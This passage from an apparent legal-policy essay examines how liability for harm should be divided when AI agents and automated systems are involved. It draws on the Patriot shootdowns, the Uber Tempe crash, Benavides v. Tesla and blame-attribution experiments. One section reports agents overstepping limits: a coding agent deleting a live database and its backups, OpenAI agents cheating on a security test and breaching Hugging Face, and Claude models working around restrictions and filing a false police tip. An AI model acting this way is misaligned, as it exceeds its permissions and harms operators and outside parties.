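The developer and the firm could have settled responsibility in advance by contract. The developer might agree to bear losses from missed fraud, and the firm those from careless approval. These terms would avoid an argument about autonomy, but the stolen payment involved both kinds of failure. A small firm that accepts a developer's standard terms may also have had no real chance to negotiate them.

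If the contract doesn't decide the matter, the law could divide the loss equally. American courts did this for more than a century when two ships collided and both were at fault. The Supreme Court abandoned the rule in *United States v. Reliable Transfer* (1975), because an equal split was unfair when one side was much more to blame. In that case the trial court had put 75 percent of the fault on the ship's owner and 25 percent on the Coast Guard, which had failed to maintain a warning light. The justices kept equal division for cases where the parties were equally at fault or their fault can't be measured fairly.

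That exception could be useful in cases involving AI agents. A court that found no reliable way to compare a badly designed summary with an excessive workload could order the developer and the firm to pay $50,000 each. It would not have to treat an expert's estimate as a measurement. As with Shapley values, though, the result would depend on how the court counted the parties.

Juries already compare different kinds of fault without a formula, so courts might rarely need to divide responsibility equally. Supporters of measuring autonomy want to replace this practice with a more consistent one, but they would have to show that their measurements are more reliable than a jury's judgment, not just that a jury's judgment is rough.

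### Autonomy under another name

A further objection is that these rules only appear to avoid assessing autonomy. The test in Directive 3000.09 is whether a weapon can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", which is very close to testing whether it is autonomous. Kolt considers a party's power to alter the agent's operation, and a person has less of that power over an agent that works without waiting for anyone. In the Berkman Klein proposal, "domestication" refers to how responsive a system is to the person or company using it, and a "wolf" is a system with no meaningful human oversight. Applying these categories requires someone to decide how unresponsive a system can become before it no longer counts as a "dog".

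The objection is right about the concepts, but it is weaker than it seems. It is much easier to tell from the firm's settings whether a user had to approve a transfer than to decide whether the agent's autonomy was 6 or 7 out of 10. It is harder to establish whether the user's approval was real, as the dispute over the Patriot missile system's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 illustrates, but an autonomy score would not make that easier.

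The objection is more serious for the word "owner", which can mean either whoever created a system or whoever has effective control over it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet while trying to cheat on a security test and broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Farrar presents this as one version of the wolf scenario. The agents had an owner in the ordinary sense, since OpenAI had created them and was easy to identify. They resembled wolves only because OpenAI did not have effective control over them.

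If the law defines an owner as whoever has effective control, a court would have to decide how much control remained when the harm occurred, which would revive the dispute over measuring autonomy. A court could identify the owner from contracts and account records if the law instead defined an owner as whoever built or ran the system. A legislature that wanted to avoid measuring autonomy would have to choose the second definition and accept that owners will sometimes pay for harm they could not have stopped, as keepers of dangerous animals have long had to do.

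## Whether a level describes who was in control when harm occurred

To establish who had effective control over a machine, a court could start with the autonomy level or mode assigned to it beforehand. That works only if the assignment matches what the people and the machine could do when the harm occurred. Accidents involving missile batteries and cars are a good test of this, because investigators have reconstructed some of them almost second by second. Three incidents involving AI agents in 2026 raise the same question.

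### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The two errors made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in the campaign, a rate that the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience working with the Patriot missile system, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a human is on the loop.

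The F/A-18 case fits neither description well. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the missile's seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

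The standby arrangement had put a person back in the loop, since nothing could fire until somebody acted. The tactical director gave the order but either did not know or did not remember that it would launch a missile. An accurate record of the mode and the order could still leave the impression that the director had chosen to fire.

An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight.

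The Tornado's crew died because Patriot mistook their aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

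The Patriot crew had a minute, much longer than people had in the car crashes below, and the authority to hold fire, but they lacked information. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, and the Tornado's identification system had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew also had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace because their battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

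The Ministry of Defence lists "autonomous" operation among the contributory factors, meaning that the battery's crew had no link of its own to headquarters. Readers could easily mistake this for evidence about the machine's autonomy.

Nobody was punished for shooting down the Tornado. The US investigation found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). The British board named eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of aircraft routes, but did not assign percentages to them.

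The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That training would suit a heavy missile attack, but this war had about 41,000 allied flights and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, so trusting the software was much more dangerous. Hawley argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto fully automated". If that's right, the mode setting is weak evidence of human control unless a court also knows how the Army trained the crew.

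A minimum decision time would not fix this. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes guaranteeing a person at least five seconds to decide whether to use lethal force. That would rule out approvals given too quickly for any thought, but the crew in the Tornado case had about a minute and still fired. The user in the invoice case had four seconds, and one more would satisfy a five-second rule without putting the new bank details on the screen.

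### The Uber test car in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had designed the system to drive a mapped route by itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. Under SAE's standard, the car would probably count as Level 4, even during a road test. But Uber's procedures required the operator to watch the road with hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and to step in to prevent a collision.

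The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such crashes, combined the car's data with video from a camera facing the operator. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Is traveling at about 44 mph | Looks down toward the center console |
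| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never predicts that she will cross its path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle directly in its path and begins a one-second pause before any braking | Still looking down |
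| 1 | Continues the pause | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, either the system was meant to check the hazard or the operator to take over, but the system did not warn the operator that the pause had begun.

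By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was 73 feet from Herzberg when it detected the emergency. Stopping from 43 mph at the hardest braking Uber's software allowed takes about 87 feet. The police estimated that the car could brake harder than that, which would cut the distance to about 68 feet. That left just enough room in principle, although brakes take a moment to reach full force. The software was also designed not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable, even to make it less severe. So for the last 1.2 seconds the software kept the car from braking as hard as it could, and the operator, who was allowed to brake hard, had no warning.

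The operator had a much better chance to intervene a few seconds earlier. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down toward the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

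Uber had removed other protections before the trip began. The car's automatic emergency braking, fitted by Volvo, switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems were incompatible. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019).

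The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, followed by Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. This ordering of causes does not divide liability. Federal law also bars using the agency's report in a suit for damages, so a jury would have needed the underlying data from another source.

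No jury decided who was responsible for Herzberg's death. Uber settled with members of her family in 2018, and in 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was the only one convicted, although a rule based on the car's automation level would have treated her as a passenger.

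### How 33 percent became $243 million

The next case had the opposite outcome. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. McGee dropped a phone, reached for it, ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so the driver had to supervise it at all times. McGee, the driver, accepted this in testimony. A liability scale that made the driver fully responsible at Level 2 would have assigned Tesla no responsibility. But in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 percent to Tesla and the rest to McGee.

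Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts Tesla was ordered to pay. Dividing the compensatory sums by 0.33 gives the full losses.

| | Full loss (approximate) | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensatory total | $129 million | $42.6 million |
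| Punitive damages | Not divided by fault | $200 million |
| Total | | About $243 million |

Each percentage point of responsibility was worth about $1.3 million in compensation, so McGee's 67 percent came to about $86 million. Tesla does not owe that amount, because in Florida a negligent party ordinarily pays only its own share. McGee was not a defendant in the case.

The jury awarded more than four-fifths of the total as punitive damages for Tesla's conduct. Even a perfect measure of who controlled the car would not have determined that amount.

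### The evidence on who controlled the Tesla

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out both sides' evidence about control and sent the main claims to trial. The times in the table's last three rows come from the car's data or were calculated from its speed.

| Before the crash | McGee | Tesla and the car |
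|---|---|---|
| Three months of ownership | Had 23 "strikeouts", which the car records when a driver is inattentive | Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict McGee's use of Autopilot |
| The final drive | Received five audible warnings and one strikeout | Tesla allowed Autopilot on this road, although the manual said that it was for highways |
| About 66 seconds | Was pressing the accelerator | The car displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake |
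| About 11 seconds | Would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet | The car later detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but sounded no alert |
| 1.65 seconds | Was looking for the phone | Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert |

Both sides agreed that McGee could have avoided the collision or reduced its severity by doing what a Level 2 driver is supposed to do. Neither disputed that in the last five seconds McGee was in a better position than Tesla to prevent it. If responsibility depended only on control in those seconds, McGee should have borne nearly all of it.

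The plaintiffs had a stronger case about Tesla's choices in the preceding months. They argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Tesla could have done all of this long before McGee dropped the phone. Judge Bloom ruled that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, "particularly given McGee's testimony that he expected Autopilot to ..." (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

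In Tesla's defense, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) reasonably argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash, and that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would also brake for hazards that don't exist. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by the phone even without Autopilot. These arguments concern causation and reasonable design. Nobody disputed that the car was at Level 2, so proving it would not have won them for either side.

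McGee had raised the speed from 45 to 62 mph by pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's speed limit but left the steering function on. The two sides had data on the car's speed and the pedal's position, but they still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled emergency braking.

Other crashes show how much can vary within one level. The first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury put no blame on Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In a later crash in Texas, a Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee never pressed his more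 than a fifth of the way. Both cars had the same level, so pedal position is better evidence of who was driving.

### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

The appeal could change the amount Tesla owes without changing its 33 percent share. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cut would leave Tesla owing about $170 million. Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the company's own share of the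 compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

A cap would also make the percentage of responsibility matter much more. If punitive damages were fixed at three times Tesla's compensatory share, each percentage point would be worth about $5.2 million instead of $1.3 million. An expert who persuaded the jury to lower Tesla's share from 33 to 30 percent would save the company more than $15 million, so both sides would have a strong incentive to dispute any measure of control.

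### A rule for shared driving

In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), law professor William Widen and vehicle-safety engineer Philip Koopman argue that SAE's levels are a poor basis for deciding liability. For crashes in which a human and a computer share the driving, they would treat the computer as a driver that owes other people a duty of care, and hold the manufacturer responsible when the computer drives negligently. They also argue that when the computer hands over control, the human should have a fair chance to take over before becoming responsible for a crash.

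This is close to the UK's transition demand, but it relies mainly on the duty of care instead of a regulator's authorization. A court could compare the computer's driving with a careful person's, without asking how its software works or how autonomous it is.

Time matters most in this proposal when a computer disengages just before a crash. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before McGee's car hit the SUV. At 62 mph, the car covered about 150 feet in that time, and McGee was not looking at the road. A log might accurately record that the human was in control at impact, but a court would be wrong to conclude that responsibility passed to McGee when Autopilot shut off. The same applies to the Uber operator, who took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

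A grace period is harder to apply when the human was supposed to be supervising all along. McGee and the Uber operator both had a duty to watch the road before any alert. A manufacturer can fairly argue that drivers who ignore that duty for a minute should not gain protection because the computer warned them late. The best answer is to ask separately whether the handover left enough time and whether the human had already neglected a job that people can realistically do. Hawley's experience with Patriot suggests that people may not realistically be able to supervise a reliable machine for long periods.

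The length of the grace period would also depend on the situation. A driver who is watching the road may need only a second or two to brake, while someone who has been reading for half an hour first has to work out what is happening. A fixed period would be easy to administer but would sometimes be too short and sometimes too long.

### Agents that went beyond their role

People in the car crashes had less control than their assigned roles suggested, but the more common problem with AI agents may be that they can do more than their roles suggest.

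In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the company's founder, the agent was working on a routine task, and nobody had asked it to delete the data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed backups. The agent had far more access than the task required.

Someone watching the agent would have counted as a human on the loop, but could hardly have understood the command and stopped it in nine seconds. The better chances to prevent the harm came earlier, when people decided what the agent's access would allow, whether a deletion needed confirmation and where to keep the backups. A different company may control each of those decisions. A level based on how closely the user was supervising the agent that day would not account for any of them.

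In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, an autonomy rating based on the intended test environment would have been wrong once the agents had reached the internet. OpenAI had built the models and was running the security test, so it was developer, deployer and user at once, and nobody had to divide responsibility among those roles. The harm fell on an outside company that had no part in supervising the agents.

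Anthropic reported a series of less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

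In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. The observer role on Feng and colleagues' scale gives a person no control over an action that nobody notices for two months.

An agent may also find a way around a restriction. If it does, a document that describes it as restricted shows what its developer intended but doesn't prove the agent's level at the time. The document may still be important evidence, because a developer who knew that the agent often worked around restrictions should have relied less on them.

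### What event logs can and cannot settle

An event log records, at the time, what a system detected, what it did and what people did in response. With a good log, investigators could answer several questions about the bookkeeping firm's stolen $100,000 that they couldn't answer from the agent's level alone.

| Record | What it could establish | What would still be in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, with the name of whoever changed them | Whether approval was on, and who decided that | Whether the setting was reasonable |
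| A copy of the user's screen | That the summary left out the new bank details | Whether the user should have looked further |
| Time from display to click | That the user took four seconds | Whether the user was careless or had too much work |
| Earlier warnings and responses | Whether the firm or the developer knew that approvals were hasty | How far back the court should look |
| Attempts to act outside the settings | Whether the agent stayed within its permissions | Whether the developer should have expected otherwise |

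The user's click needs the most careful interpretation because it doesn't show whether the user was paying attention. In the Tempe case, the NTSB could tell what the operator was doing because a camera faced her. The car's driving data alone would have shown only that she did not intervene for several seconds, which could also be true of someone who was watching closely and trusted the car. Few offices film their employees' eyes, and most people would object to being filmed this way, so a court will often have to infer attention from the speed and pattern of approvals.

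Someone also has to keep the log and hand it over. After the war in Iraq, the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed in the friendly-fire incidents. In the Benavides case, the parties fought over the data, and Tesla later argued that the judge should not have admitted some of that evidence. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, and that a hacker working with the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car. A client suing over an office agent could face the same difficulty. A legislature could require the developer and the firm to preserve the log after an incident, and let a court presume that any data they fail to produce would have counted against them.

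Even with a complete log, a court has to choose which period to examine, and that choice depends on what each party owed to others, which no sensor can record. The shorter the period, the more responsible the nearest person will look. McGee had more control than Tesla over the last five seconds, but over the preceding three months Tesla had a record of 23 strikeouts and the power to restrict Autopilot. Similarly, the Uber operator could have prevented the crash by watching the road for a few more seconds, while Uber could have kept a second operator in the car.

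All of these cases ended in an accident or at least an unintended action, so they are not a fair sample of how levels perform. On millions of ordinary trips, a Level 2 driver probably watches the road well enough that the level correctly describes who is in control. But courts deal with the trips that went wrong, and one of the main reasons trips go wrong is that a person has stopped doing the assigned job. A level fixed in advance is therefore good evidence of who was supposed to be in control but poor evidence of who could have prevented the harm.

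Logs would be better evidence on that second question whenever they recorded the settings, the information available to each person and the time each person had to use it. For the F/A-18, they would need to include the batteries' automatic mode, the order to ready the launchers, and whether the director's display made clear that the order would fire a missile.

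## Whether more autonomy in the machine means less responsibility for people

A complete log could show how much the office agent decided for itself, but a court would still need a reason to hold people less liable because of it. Every liability scale is based on the assumption that people become less responsible as a machine becomes more autonomous. That could be true of how people assign blame, or of who morally deserves it. Even then, a rule based on it could work badly, because developers and users would change their behavior to suit the rule.

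### Blame shifts once and then stops

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and the US to judge a fictional crime. An AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user named Henry Brown. In one version, Brown tells the AI to break into the accounts to make money. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank. In the last, he mentions that he wants money for a political campaign but asks for nothing, and the AI decides for itself that money would increase its influence.

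About 160 people each read one version. They rated Brown and the AI separately, each on a scale from 0 to 100, so the two ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total.

| Version | Blame for the AI | Blame for Brown | AI as a cause | Brown as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown sets the goal and the means | 47 | 87 | 62 | 82 |
| Brown sets the goal, the AI chooses the means | 74 | 50 | 80 | 51 |
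| The AI chooses both | 73 | 49 | 78 | 48 |

Blame for Brown falls by 37 points when the AI chooses the means. It falls by less than one more point when the AI also chooses the goal, and blame for the AI doesn't rise. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a further drop of roughly 13 points, but probably not one as large as the first. These ratings therefore show only one step, whereas a five-level liability scale depends on there being several.

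Even that step is hard to attribute to autonomy alone, because Brown's intentions change too. In the first version he is "a malicious user" who orders a crime, and in the other two he has no criminal intent. Some of the 37-point drop in his blame may therefore reflect his innocence. Between the second and third versions, the AI becomes much more autonomous but Brown remains innocent, and his blame hardly changes. Carro and Lagnado note that in all three versions people saw the party who chose to commit the crime as the main cause. In the invoice case, only the fraudster intended the theft, so a drop in blame that depends on intent would not help to divide the loss among the developer, the firm and the user.

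### The same act, done by a person or a machine

Carro and Lagnado then showed another 160 people a version that swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and Brown hacked the bank. The table compares the blame for each role with the earlier results.

| What the party did | Blame if it was the AI | Blame if it was Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 57 | 87 |
| Carried out the order | 47 | 87 |
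| Asked only for money | 26 | 50 |
| Chose to hack after that request | 74 | 94 |

People blamed Brown 20 to 40 points more than the AI for doing the same thing. Carro and Lagnado suggest that perceived autonomy explains much of this, since a person ordered to commit a crime is freer to refuse than an AI is. If so, people connect autonomy with responsibility, but they think even a very independent AI has less autonomy than a human.

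Another experiment added the AI's developer to the story. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not done enough security testing, and Brown had left the AI running while he went grocery shopping. People gave the developer 82 points of blame, the AI 68 and Brown 36. Brown's blame fell from 50 in the story without the developer, even though the new story gave him an extra fault. The AI's blame did not change significantly.

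The developer's blame was also nearly as high, at 78, when Brown ordered the crime himself. This is a problem for a scale that moves liability to the developer as autonomy rises, because people blamed the developer heavily either way. But the comparison is imperfect, because in the version with the criminal order, the developer knew that the AI could help attack banks and released it anyway, which may have raised its blame.

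The description of the AI also affected blame. When Carro and Lagnado described it as a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out, Brown's blame for the vague request fell from 50 to 28, although his actions were the same. A lawyer could try to reduce a user's blame in the same way, by presenting the office agent to the jury as several components.

### Experiments in which people take more of the blame

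Earlier experiments conflict on whether people blame machines more than humans, partly because of the situations they describe. An AI that decides to rob a bank has made an obvious and terrible choice, whereas most workplace errors involve no such choice.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) used a more ordinary setting in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*. Their four studies, with about 1,800 participants in total, described a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake while processing loans, such as rejecting applicants unfairly. Participants did not learn which member had caused the mistake. They held a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. They did so even when they had to imagine being that team member.

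Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived autonomy explained the effect. People saw the AI as working within limits that others had set, so they attributed the decision to the human. This finding supports the link between autonomy and responsibility, but it is a poor basis for a scale of AI agents because the studies compared an AI with a human colleague. A comparison between level 3 and level 4 agents might show no difference.

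The invoice case is closer to the bank team case than to the hacking case, because the agent and the user both missed the fraud and neither did anything dramatic. Jurors who reacted like these participants would lean toward blaming the user, despite the four seconds and the one-line summary.

### Where the machine's share goes

Some jurors will blame the AI itself, although it can't pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors two cases each, from a set of four that included the deletion of a business's data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. About 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They then learned that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again without it.

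Three jurors who started with identical percentages in a case about a leaked manuscript ended up far apart:

| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | None |
| Another roughly kept the others' proportions | 12% | 47% | 41% | None |
| Another moved blame to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | None |

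If each party paid only its own share of a $100,000 loss, the deployer would owe $55,000, $47,000 or $30,000. Jurors blamed the AI in 97 judgments. In 71 of them, the victim or the user took on some of the fault that could have gone to the deployer. In 26, the shift toward the victim or user was larger than it would have been if the other parties' shares had stayed in the same proportions.

The jurors' comments show that people can draw opposite conclusions from an agent's independence. In the data loss case, one juror put 65 percent of the fault on the AI because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate fault in the deployer. Another gave the AI 35 percent and pointed out that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

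An expert who testified that the office agent was highly autonomous might therefore encourage some jurors to blame the agent, and part of that blame could end up with the client. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, which would protect a victim if jurors had shifted blame to a user with no money. They acknowledge that this wouldn't help a victim whom jurors had blamed directly.

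### The responsibility gap

People's intuitions can be wrong, so the link between machine autonomy and human responsibility also needs a moral argument. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

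A machine that learns during use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, then runs into a child and injures him. The manufacturer didn't program the dog to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. In another example, an elevator that learns from traffic in the building strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. Matthias argues that for a growing class of such events, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

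The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007. According to *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies*, a chapter on the debate, both philosophers would apply that conclusion to a self-driving car that hits someone. Sparrow holds that the machine can't bear the responsibility itself, because only something that others can punish can be responsible.

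A liability scale works only if this argument applies by degrees. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an encyclopedia entry, summarizes Matthias as arguing that the less people can directly control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. On this view, the bookkeeping firm would be less responsible for a payment that its agent made alone than for one that an employee had approved.

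### Choosing to delegate

But the firm did have control when it decided to let the agent make payments. Someone who drives blindfolded can't predict whom they will hit, but that doesn't excuse them, because they can predict that they might hit somebody. Similarly, the firm couldn't know which invoice would be fake, but it could know that fake invoices would arrive and that the agent would miss some.

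Matthias accepts part of this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without properly advertising their dangers. The same reasoning covers a deployer who ignores a warning. It also suggests that more autonomy in the machine can mean more responsibility for people, because the more a machine decides for itself, the more depends on the decision to use it, and the more care that decision requires. A firm that lets an agent move $100,000 without approval has made a riskier choice than one that only lets it draft emails.

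This reply leaves a smaller gap in responsibility. Suppose a deployer tests an agent properly, limits its access and watches for trouble, and the agent still causes harm that nobody could reasonably have expected. Blaming the deployer for delegating would be unfair if delegating was the sensible choice. Matthias gives the example of a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms. A patient wrongly diagnosed with cancer is harmed, even though the designers made a defensible choice.

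Even if nobody deserves blame in such a case, victims can still be compensated. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Strict liability also covers harm without requiring fault, by charging the business that profits from the risk. The responsibility gap is therefore a better argument for compensation without fault than for reducing a careless company's share of responsibility as its agent becomes more autonomous.

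### Blame has no fixed total

"Less responsibility" can mean that someone deserves less blame or that they owe a smaller share of the damages, and one can be true without the other. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal, neither is less to blame because the other was there. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman used such reasoning in 1985 to reject the idea that people who cause a harm divide a fixed amount of responsibility among themselves. Philosophers disagree about cases where it took both shots to kill, which are more like a loss that required several parties' mistakes.

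Damages do have a fixed total, because the client can't collect the full $100,000 from each defendant.

If damages are divided in proportion to blame, a developer can owe much more because someone else is blamed less, even when its own blame barely changes. In Carro and Lagnado's ratings, Brown received 88 points of blame and the developer 78 when Brown ordered the crime. When the AI chose to hack, Brown received 36 and the developer 82. If a court left out the AI and divided a $100,000 loss in proportion to these ratings, the developer would owe about $47,000 in the first case and $69,000 in the second.

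That may be a fair way to divide a loss between two defendants, but the shares don't show how well or badly the developer and the user behaved. The calculation is also valid only if the ratings form a ratio scale, which nothing in the experiment establishes.

### Operators who take the blame for the system

Matthias worries that nobody will be responsible, while Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, worries that the wrong person will be blamed. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

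In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether the public blames operators this way. Their 250 participants read about a car that drives itself successfully for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. In some versions the driver had been watching the road, in others reading the news or choosing a podcast, and in others daydreaming.

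Participants understood that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to prevent the crash, but still blamed them about 10 points more than attentive drivers. They blamed daydreamers about as much as drivers who had chosen to read. They held the driver far more responsible than either the car or its manufacturer, and didn't shift blame to either when the driver was less able to intervene.

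The participants may have been right to blame a driver who chose to read the news, since that choice caused the driver's lack of awareness. The case of the daydreaming driver is harder. Beckers and colleagues review research showing that people are bad at staying vigilant while they supervise automation, even for short periods. Their minds wander when the work is monotonous, and when something goes wrong they often don't have the time they need to understand the situation.

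Crash reports are consistent with this research. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers reports from 2015 to 2025. Distracted driving made up 28.7 percent of contributing factors in crashes involving cars with low-level automation, and 9.8 percent in crashes involving other vehicles. This comparison can't prove that automation caused the distraction. Speeding was also more common in the automated cars, so their drivers may differ from other drivers, and journalists may look harder for a distracted driver when a car was partly driving itself.

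So a user who approves 300 of the office agent's payments a day will miss some frauds even if the screen shows everything. Douer and Meyer's model implies that such an approver may add almost nothing to the agent's decision. It would be unfair to treat the approver as the main safeguard, but most participants in Beckers's experiment would probably do so. The manufacturer's one-third share of responsibility in *Benavides v. Tesla* suggests that real jurors may do better after they hear evidence about the company.

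### What a developer gains from a nominal approver

A liability scale would give developers a financial reason to create moral crumple zones. Suppose an unsupervised payment agent lets through $100,000 of fraud a year. The developer pays for all of it at level 5 and for half of it at level 4. The developer adds an approval button, which moves the agent to level 4, but users click so quickly that they catch only 5 percent of the fraud. The button prevents $5,000 of losses and saves the developer $52,500.

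The firm might also like the button, as long as employees don't have to check each payment carefully before clicking it. Checking each of the 300 daily payments for two minutes would take ten hours, more than one employee's working day. Both companies would benefit if a quick click counted as human approval, while the user would carry much of the legal risk.

According to Beckers and colleagues, manufacturers of partially automated vehicles use their terms of use to make drivers liable, by requiring them to stay vigilant and be ready to take over at any time. This shows that a company can use a contract to make people a safeguard without knowing whether they can do the job. It doesn't prove that any manufacturer chose a low level of automation to avoid liability, because these cars do need a driver's attention.

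### What a user gains from a vague instruction

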